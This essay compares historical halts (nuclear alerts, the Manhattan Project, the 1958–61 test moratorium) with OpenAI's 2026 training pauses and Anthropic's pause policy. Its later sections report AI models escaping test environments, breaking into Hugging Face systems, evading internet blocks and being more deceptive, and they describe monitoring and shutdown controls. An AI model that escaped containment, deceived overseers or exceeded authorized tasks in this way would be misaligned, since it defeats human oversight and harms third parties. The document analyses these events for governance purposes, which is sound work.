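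Neither alert led to war, and wars rarely begin mainly because the attacker expects to be attacked very soon. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for such cases among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 in a standard dataset. He found only three, or about 4.5 percent: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He saw other motives even in those.

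The first of the three is open to dispute. If Copeland is right about Germany's motives, it was mainly a preventive war, and Reiter's count drops to two.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, gives a much higher estimate. He classifies 29 percent of 79 wars between 1816 and 1997 as preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 percent depending on the coding. But he counts every war in which a state satisfied with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it, and says he cannot reliably distinguish preemptive from preventive wars in his data. His figure is therefore compatible with Reiter's.

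There are several plausible reasons why preemption is rare. Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, points out that a government can hardly ever be sure whether an enemy is preparing to attack or only taking precautions, so striking first swaps a possible war for a certain one. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* adds that the advantage of going first has to outweigh the whole cost of fighting, which it seldom does. MIT OpenCourseWare notes for a course on the causes of war suggest that states rarely see themselves as threatening and so do not expect others to fear them. This keeps reciprocal fear from building, though it can also make a government careless about frightening its rivals.

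Reiter's count is strong evidence that most wars do not start with a spiral of fear, but weaker evidence that such spirals are safe, because he counted wars and not crises. Estimating the danger would require knowing what share of tense confrontations with a large first-move advantage ended in war, and very few of those confrontations have involved nuclear weapons. If an alert like that of 1962 carried a one in ten chance of war, two such alerts would still both pass without war 81 percent of the time.

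Preemptive wars may also be rare because governments take precautions against them. Kennedy held back partly because he feared a spiral, and from the late 1950s the United States spent heavily on forces that did not need to fire first. This explanation works well for the Cold War but less well for the nineteenth century, when preemptive wars were rare even though governments had taken few such precautions.

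The war of 1967 fits Schelling's theory well. A year earlier, he had used the Israeli army as an example in *Arms and Influence*. Most of its soldiers were reservists, and once Israel mobilized them, it could not keep so many workers away from their jobs for long. It would then have to choose between striking and negotiating before its readiness ran out. Betts gives much the same reason for Israel's decision to strike in 1967, and considers the war the one clearly justified preemptive war.

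### Making it safer to stop

The surest remedy was to build forces that could survive an attack. American Polaris submarines began patrolling in 1960, and Minuteman missiles in underground silos followed two years later. Schelling worked out how such forces change his game. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 0.9, so that a 10 percent suspicion is enough to make a country strike. If hidden weapons cut the chance of success to one in three for both sides, the expected gain falls to 0.3, and it takes a 70 percent suspicion to make a country strike. (This treats a failed surprise attack like a war that both sides start together.) Both sides could then wait when in doubt.

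Schelling concluded from this that a country can gain by making its rival's forces safer, even at its own expense. In an essay first published in 1960, he called for "military collaboration with potential enemies" to make war less likely (Schelling, 2005).

Better warning was a less reliable substitute. As Schelling explained, a radar system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and for a given budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. Keeping bombers in the air was also risky. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the United States then stopped flying bombers on alert with nuclear weapons on board.

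The hotline dealt with the other half of the problem, each side's estimate of what its rival was about to do. During the Cuban crisis, a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. Khrushchev broadcast his final offer on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link. Schelling called it "at least a ceremony that acknowledged the problem", but it proved useful in the Middle East war of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American planes heading towards the ship were on a rescue mission.

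A fast line does not make a message believable, as the telegrams between the Tsar and the Kaiser had shown.

The last remedy was to plan for standing down from an alert as carefully as for raising one. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) discussed a fictional war in which the decision-makers had no organization for stopping it. He wanted the armed forces to give up some speed and simplicity so that bombers could return to base in good order. American bombers already had a rule to turn back at a set point unless they received a further order to attack. An AI company could adopt a similar rule, under which a training run stops at fixed points unless someone with authority approves the next stage.

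The largest reduction in alert levels came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all American strategic bombers off alert, together with the missiles due for retirement under a new treaty, without waiting for an agreement or inspectors. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that Soviet bombers would stand down too. Bush could go first because American submarines were still at sea, and he could have put the bombers back on alert if Gorbachev had refused.

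## Two nuclear programs: the bomb project of 1944–45 and the test moratorium of 1958–61

The nuclear alerts of 1962 and 1973 lasted days or weeks, and ending them mostly meant sending crews and aircraft back to their usual places. A program to develop a new weapon is more like an AI program because it lasts for years and builds up laboratories, factories and careers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, continued after many of its scientists had lost their main reason for joining. But from late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for nearly three years without a treaty.

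### The bomb project after the German threat faded

Many of the project's physicists had fled Europe and feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. According to a dissertation by Houghton, the Americans believed that the German project was well ahead of their own.

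General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence mission called Alsos to follow the Allied armies and find out whether Germany had a bomb. When the armies took Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, went to the university, where the Nazis had installed several leading scientists. The men he found there would not talk, but they had left a large collection of papers, as HistoryNet recounts. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time", as quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. By the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb project would probably fail, and they never built the factories it would have needed.

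Goudsmit wrote in his memoir that he was delighted because the United States would not have to use its own bomb. An army officer told him that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

One scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left the project. He had come with a British team to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of soldiers a day fighting Germany. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. In remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he thought the Germans might still find a shortcut to a bomb. Towards the end of the year he learned that they had given up trying to build one, and he asked to go home. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

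Rotblat's departure did not start a debate at Los Alamos. The laboratory's intelligence chief had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had made most of it up. The chief admitted that the file was worthless, but still told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Colleagues who might have agreed with him never heard his argument. Holdren's obituary, *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

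Rotblat later asked others why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations were right. They planned to join the debate about using the bomb only after the first test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but were afraid of damaging their careers. Rotblat believed that all these people were a minority and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide.

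He published this account forty years later, so it is weak evidence of how common each reason was, but other participants remembered something similar. Robert Wilson, who led a physics division at Los Alamos, organized a meeting about what the bomb would mean for civilization. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued there that the world needed to know about the bomb before it settled the postwar order, and the work continued. Wilson later regretted not even considering leaving when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder than in the weeks after that surrender.

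The German threat was never as central to the government's reasons for building the bomb as it was to the scientists'. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project was already discussing the Japanese fleet as a first target. In September 1944, two months before Goudsmit reached Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. His discovery changed little for officials in Washington because they were still at war. A program with several purposes can lose one and continue for the others. To stop the project, somebody would have needed the government's agreement beforehand that work would continue only while Germany was a threat, and nobody had obtained it.

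### Escalation of commitment

The project's leaders also worried about the money. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilization office, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. In May the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project, tried to talk Byrnes out of using the bomb. Szilard recalled Byrnes answering that Congress would want to know what it had got for its $2 billion.

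Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. The psychologist Barry Staw published the best-known experiment on it in 1976. He asked 240 students at the University of Illinois to play the financial officer of a struggling company. Half chose which of its two divisions, consumer or industrial products, should get $10 million for research. The other half learned that another officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

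Students put the most new money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that they gave it 64.8 percent of the new money, about $13 million, while students whose own choice had done well reinvested only 46 percent. Staw thought people were trying to justify their first decision by making it succeed.

Armstrong and his co-authors criticize this design because the students did not have enough information to work out which division would earn more from the new money, so investing in either could have been reasonable. They also gave Staw's case to 365 students of their own, changing the research budget to one for advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons, people with bad results reinvested 54 percent on average and people with good results about 55 percent.

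Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated the original version with 400 Americans online and published the results in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*. On average, participants gave the previously chosen division these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| | Good results | Bad results |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant made the first choice** | 11.5 | 8.4 |
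| **Another officer made it** | 9.0 | 7.0 |

People still favored their own earlier choice, by about $1.9 million on average. But they gave a failing division less than a successful one, the reverse of what Staw found. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 Polish speakers and found no effect of responsibility. Their participants gave more to whichever division was doing better.

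The most striking part of Staw's result, that failure makes people invest more, therefore looks doubtful. The simpler claim, that people tend to continue because they have already spent money and time, has more support, including from a 2012 review of over 160 studies. The strength of this effect on a government is harder to judge, because students dividing imaginary money don't answer to voters or auditors.

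The theory fits the Manhattan Project badly, because the project was not failing. By early 1945 its most expensive factories were running and a bomb was months away. An official who ignored everything already spent would still have found that finishing would cost little compared with what the government expected to gain.

### Technological momentum

In a 1969 article on the German chemical industry, the historian Thomas Hughes offered an explanation that depends less on psychology. Before the First World War, BASF had learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure, and during the war it greatly expanded this work to supply explosives. When the war ended, it still had the engineers, equipment and skills, and looked for new uses for them. It turned to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. By then it had merged into IG Farben, and when oil prices collapsed,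 the petrol could not compete. The company sought government help and signed a contract with the Nazi regime in December 1933. Later historians revised parts of this account, but the general idea lasted.

Hughes called it technological momentum. In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification, he applied the term to power companies and the banks and factories connected to them. As a system grows, more people have jobs, training and investments that are useful only if it continues in the same direction, so a system that is fairly easy to redirect when young becomes much harder to redirect as it ages. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he saw both social pressures and technical possibilities behind the course a technology takes. *Momentum*, an essay on the concept, adds that changing direction often costs so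 much that the path looks predetermined, though it isn't.

This describes the Manhattan Project better. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and its factories in Tennessee and Washington State existed to make uranium and plutonium for bombs. They kept running after Japan surrendered, and by 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs.

The idea of momentum is more useful if it also helps explain why some large programs stop, because it is easy to say that any program that continued must have had momentum. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends Hughes's account to the later life of large systems, when opponents may challenge them and they may shrink.

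The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the American government was building in Texas, had many of the features that are supposed to make a program hard to stop. By October 1993 workers had dug more than 22 kilometres of a planned 87-kilometre tunnel, and the government had spent about $2 billion. Some 2,000 people worked at the laboratory. Supporters warned that all this would go to waste, but the House of Representatives voted about two to one to end the project, and Congress provided $640 million to close it down.

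The collider's estimated cost had risen from less than $6 billion to more than $11 billion, so stopping would save about $9 billion. Foreign governments had contributed less than the planners hoped. The end of the Cold War had weakened the case for showing off American science, and most of the jobs were in Texas, which gave other states little reason to defend the project. The 1992 election had also brought in 110 new members of the House, many of whom had promised to cut the deficit. If Dhanda and colleagues are right that people favor their own earlier choices, it was easier for these new members to stop the collider because they had not chosen it.

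That June the House had kept the space station, another expensive project with a troubled history, by one vote. The station's contractors were spread over many more states. Sunk costs did not decide the outcome for either project. Congress seems to have cared more about who would lose by stopping and about the remaining bill. It could avoid most of that bill by stopping, whereas an AI company with firm contracts for computing could not.

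### How the testing stopped

The moratorium on nuclear tests began under public pressure. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and several inhabited islands, and people in many countries began to fear fallout. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the other nuclear powers to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, while the Americans were about to start one, so Washington saw the announcement as propaganda.

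That summer Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to study whether a test ban could be policed. They proposed a monitoring network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin, provided the Soviet Union did too. Britain made the same offer.

All three governments hurried to finish their experiments before the halt began. The United States set off 37 devices in Nevada in seven weeks. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September and fired its last two shots on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had opened. Eisenhower said that these tests had released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold back for the time being. The halt therefore started with a dispute over whether the Soviet Union had already broken it, and survived because Eisenhower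 chose to overlook the two late tests and the Soviet Union then stopped.

### What each side could see

Nobody built the stations proposed in Geneva, so during the moratorium each side relied on its own instruments outside the other's territory. The United States had seismographs, microphones tuned to distant pressure waves, and aircraft that collected radioactive dust. It could be fairly confident of detecting a test in the atmosphere, but it could not reliably detect a small underground one. It also had no inspectors in Soviet laboratories or at Soviet test sites to check for preparations to resume testing.

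Data from the Nevada tests of 1958 showed that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that exploding a bomb in a very large cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A country would have had to dig such a cavity in secret, but the calculation gave opponents of a treaty a strong argument.

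On 29 December 1959, after another meeting of experts had ended in disagreement, Eisenhower announced that the American promise not to test would expire two days later. The United States would then be "free to resume nuclear weapons testing", but would not do so without advance notice. The Soviet Union had promised that summer not to test unless a Western country did. From January 1960 the moratorium therefore rested on an American promise to give notice and a conditional Soviet promise not to test. France, which had made neither promise, tested its first bomb in the Sahara six weeks later, and Soviet leaders eventually used the French tests as an excuse to resume their own.

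A limited treaty still looked possible that spring. The Americans proposed a treaty that left out underground tests too small to identify, and the Soviets accepted on condition that both sides also refrain from those tests. But on 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit where the leaders had hoped to make progress collapsed.

By August 1961 some American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was testing secretly underground. President Kennedy asked a panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to investigate. The panel found no proof either way, and the Soviet Union, if it was keeping its word, had no good way to prove it. The panel also thought that the United States did not urgently need to test.

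### Keeping ready to test again

The moratorium did not forbid designing weapons, and laboratories on both sides continued to do so. It also did not define a test precisely. Between January 1960 and August 1961, Los Alamos carried out 35 secret experiments with real bomb parts and very small amounts of nuclear material to find out whether certain weapons might go off in an accident. Each released no more energy than a few pounds of ordinary explosive. Eisenhower approved them on the understanding that they were not weapons tests. The Soviet government did not know about them and might have considered them tests. The parties to an agreement to stop training frontier models would also have to decide which smaller experiments remain acceptable.

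American readiness to test in the atmosphere declined badly during the moratorium. The military task force for Pacific tests had broken up, and specialists had moved to other work. In a March 1962 speech, Kennedy said that first-rate scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen, and that a free country could not keep large laboratories on standby "waiting for some other nation to break an agreement". His government had examined that option and decided it was impossible. Kennedy had reason to exaggerate because he was defending his decision to resume atmospheric testing, but the American delay in resuming those tests after the moratorium ended supports his account.

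The Soviet government could prepare in secret and order its scientists to stay. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing that resuming would help the Americans more, because they could use new tests to improve their weapons. Khrushchev told him in front of the others to leave politics to the politicians.

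### September 1961

The Soviet Union surprised Washington on 31 August by announcing that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb in the atmosphere the next day. Over about two months it carried out more than fifty tests, including one of 50 megatons, the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. The Berlin crisis was under way that autumn, East Germany had begun building the Wall a few weeks before the announcement, and Khrushchev wanted to look strong.

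Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first proposed that all three countries at least stop testing in the atmosphere. The Soviet tests continued, and on 5 September Kennedy ordered underground tests. The first, a small one, took place in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. The United States managed only about ten by the end of the year. It did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had done so.

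The Soviet Union was better placed when the moratorium ended, since it chose the date and had its devices ready. It used its tests to improve its large hydrogen bombs in particular. But the United States lost some months in one kind of testing and very little of its overall strength. It had roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons, and a new design takes years to deploy. In 1962 it carried out 96 tests to the Soviet Union's 79.

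A party's response window is the time it has to act after learning that its rival has broken an agreement and before the rival's gain is decisive. For nuclear tests in 1961 the window was probably years long, so responding eight months late was tolerable. The two sides' existing weapons also provided some crisis stability, because a few better warheads would not have made it safe for either side to attack.

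The halt lasted nearly three years with so little monitoring probably mainly because each side could detect the kind of cheating that would have mattered most, and could wait to see whether it happened. Both had also finished a large round of tests in 1958 and had plenty of results to study. Either would have lost support abroad by openly resuming tests. These reasons made waiting attractive for a while, but the moratorium did not require real warning before a side left it, and it depended on two leaders, either of whom could change his mind.

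### The treaty of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager for an agreement, but the talks on a complete test ban were stuck on inspections. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, and Khrushchev would allow no more than three. In July negotiators in Moscow set the problem aside and agreed on a narrower treaty in less than two weeks.

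The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows them underground, as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country. Each side could check most of this from outside the other's borders, so the treaty needed no inspectors. A country must give three months' notice before withdrawing, which neither side had promised to do in 1958.

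The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. The two countries moved their testing underground, and each carried out most of its tests after 1963. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The American military chiefs would support the treaty only if the government avoided another loss of readiness. Kennedy promised them an active program of underground tests, well-funded laboratories, better detection of foreign tests, and preparations to resume atmospheric testing quickly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The United States kept aircraft, instruments and a base on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific ready for atmospheric tests into the 1970s.

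## OpenAI's training pauses, August to October 2026

OpenAI twice interrupted the training of its strongest models in the summer and autumn of 2026. It also postponed its largest planned training run and cancelled the release of a finished model. The company made all these decisions itself, and judged for itself when it was safe to go on. It had no agreement with its competitors that they would stop too, whereas the nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 partly because each expected the others to do the same.

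The trouble began in July, when OpenAI models escaped their environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out levels of dangerous capability and what the company will do when a model reaches them. The top level for hacking is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

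On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model called Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, including isolated test environments and limits on network access, and continued the rest.

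Press accounts differ on what the framework required at this point. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the threshold until the company had worked out further safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's actions fit the second description better, since at the threshold the company stopped only the work that lacked the new safeguards.

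OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra met the threshold. It confirmed this only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, which calls Astra the first model at that level. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, the riskier work would have continued for more than three weeks. It did not announce another stop when it confirmed the result. By then it was describing the stronger safeguards it would need to release the model.

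### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring to more kinds of work. It did not announce a pause in pretraining.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two weeks ended. The run had not begun, so this was a delay rather than an interruption. OpenAI gave no date for starting it and first wanted to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of the models' alignment, using smaller training runs that continued in the meantime.

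Many Astra jobs also stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. Forkast reported that some lower-risk Astra training had resumed, but quoted a description of the company as "very far from everything running back to normal".

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra. The dates suggest that the incident mattered more for the RL pause. On 18 August OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so it had probably begun by 4 August, before the finding about Astra. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, dates the company's first halt to July. Yet according to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

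OpenAI had already made smaller stops in July, although Fortune calls the later pause the first time the company had halted parts of its development over safety. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each job separately.

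The other stop that month involved a model built for long tasks. OpenAI withdrew the model from its own staff after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company restored limited access once it had new tests, better monitoring and more controls for users, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

OpenAI's August announcements do not name the people who made these decisions. The company's November safety document gives some idea of the structure, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage of a model's development. A safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, oversees those decisions.

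### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model in training got around its internet restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run the same day. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference means running a model to produce output.

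This pause was broader than the one in August because it covered every stage of training as well as evaluation. It did not cover less capable models or tool-free use of the strongest models.

OpenAI said its safety case, the argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the first assumption was wrong, and the safety cases for other training runs presumably relied on it too.

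OpenAI's later summary dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the full pause may have been shorter. The incident report says the company "subsequently decided" to stop the other work, and Condon puts that decision on Friday 25 September. If he is right, most of the affected work stopped for about six days.

The company would resume only after it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and its testers had made further attempts to break through. It also added blocks in two independent layers, so that a failure in one alone would not let a model out.

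TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to start a new run with alignment improvements rather than resume training the model that had reached the internet. This gave up work that an ordinary pause would have kept.

### A release called off

On 28 September, during the pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

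OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, so the decision delayed customers by perhaps a month. It was also easy to carry out, since the company only had to withhold the model. But OpenAI gave up a planned product launch because of test results, while it was already losing research time to the pause.

### How long it took to stop one run

In September OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes of the model's contact with the chatbot, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. The model therefore ran for up to two hours and 48 minutes after it first broke the restriction.

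OpenAI had announced a rule for such cases a month earlier. In its new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine what the model has been doing. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

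That rule probably applied to the September run, because the new monitoring covered all RL training with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, the run continued about two hours past the limit.

It is not clear how much of that time the staff spent deciding to stop the run and how much trying to stop it. If they spent most of it investigating or looking for someone to approve the shutdown, the obstacle was organizational. If they decided quickly but could not stop the run, the obstacle was mechanical, and a better switch would have solved most of the problem.

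OpenAI has since built such a switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can cut off that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The system acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if the researcher who wrote a program forgot to include a way to stop it. The delay arises because the computers store each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The system also stops model output if it breaks down, much as the Cold War bombers turned back if they received no further order.

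Speed matters because some research jobs are very large. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents collaborating on the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent took one action a minute, together they would take 1.5 million actions in two and a half hours, but fewer than 6,000 in 35 seconds. Nobody could check so many actions one by one, and the models taking them may not have finished their safety training.

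But the 35 seconds begin only after somebody has decided to stop. If the staff took two hours to decide, Control Room would save little time. OpenAI has tried to remove this delay for one kind of breach by stopping a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It also had an automatic stop in September, which failed. The company continually has its strongest models try to break out of their restrictions, and it would need to test the shutdown as regularly to know that it works.

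### What stopping cost

The new monitoring requires extra computing for as long as it runs. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the inference it watches, though this varies a lot between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* could give the impression from its headline that the whole company needs a fifth more computing. If the monitored work took up half of a company's computing, monitoring would add about 10 percent to the total.

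In August OpenAI also wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure for the cost, which included the time engineers spent rebuilding shared systems and moving jobs one by one.

OpenAI has also said that pausing training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind, and it wants all developers to accept the same limits. In August, its main rival, Anthropic, said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, which gave OpenAI little reason to expect Anthropic to pause too.

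The two training pauses together lasted at most 25 days, a fairly small loss of time, and OpenAI kept part of its research going throughout. As far as its announcements show, neither pause covered products it was already selling. OpenAI could therefore keep earning money, which made these pauses a mild test of the financial obstacle.

### Whether a company's own pause is enough

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was sceptical of the August announcement. It reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or pausing some work, but that "neither is stopping", and noted that the leading companies had settled on the bland word "pacing". Just over a week earlier, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had asked whether the companies would really slow down or their financial ambitions would win.

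There are good reasons to be suspicious of the pauses. The public learned about the two-week pause only after it had apparently ended. Condon reports that the September decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. The Senate was already investigating the company over Hugging Face. Announcing a pause at that moment may have helped OpenAI's reputation as well as its security.

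The pauses were also short, but this is a weaker criticism, because a company that stops to repair a particular fault can reasonably restart once the repair works. OpenAI also accepted losses that a pause for show would not have required. It abandoned the model that had reached the internet, shelved a release, and disclosed that its automatic shutdown had failed. It told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems appeared.

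Still, OpenAI could plan both pauses around repairs that its engineers knew how to make. A halt would be harder to sustain if nobody knew how to make the next model safe, because the company might have to wait months or years while competitors continued.

The lack of an outside check is more serious. In September OpenAI chose the conditions for resuming, and it also judged whether it had met them. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research had published their own reports on the July incident, but OpenAI did not require an outsider's approval before it restarted on 1 October. If the company had lowered its standards to save a week, competitors and the public would have had little chance of noticing.

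The American government was not asking for a longer pause either. President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead.

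## Anthropic's promise to pause and its delayed training run, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI decided on each of its 2026 pauses within weeks of finding a fault. Anthropic, by contrast, had promised in writing in September 2023 to stop training stronger models if its safeguards could not keep up with them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. In November 2026 it told investors that it had reached one of the thresholds in its safety policy, and at the end of that month it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

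### The promise of 2023

Anthropic made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into "AI Safety Levels" by their dangerous capabilities and set out the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason to start on safeguards early, because it would never have to pause if they were ready in time.

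The promise bound only Anthropic. That same autumn, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an early proposal under which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed the tests, its developer would pause certain research and tell the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting a safety standard.

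Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree to pause together, let a single auditor test all their models, or follow a law requiring them to pause. They found the idea promising but warned that an agreement among competitors might break antitrust law. Anthropic's policy had most of the same steps, but not the one in which competitors also pause.

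### The revision of February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the earlier promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, 2026). Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

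The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Of those recommendations Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", as quoted by Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. An appendix on competitors keeps a narrower promise to delay:

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **When it applies** | Safeguards fall behind the models | Safeguards fall behind the models and Anthropic has a significant lead |
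| **What Anthropic does** | "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
| **When it ends** | The safeguards are ready | Anthropic has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or has lost its lead |

Under the new wording, a competitor can release Anthropic from its promise by catching up.

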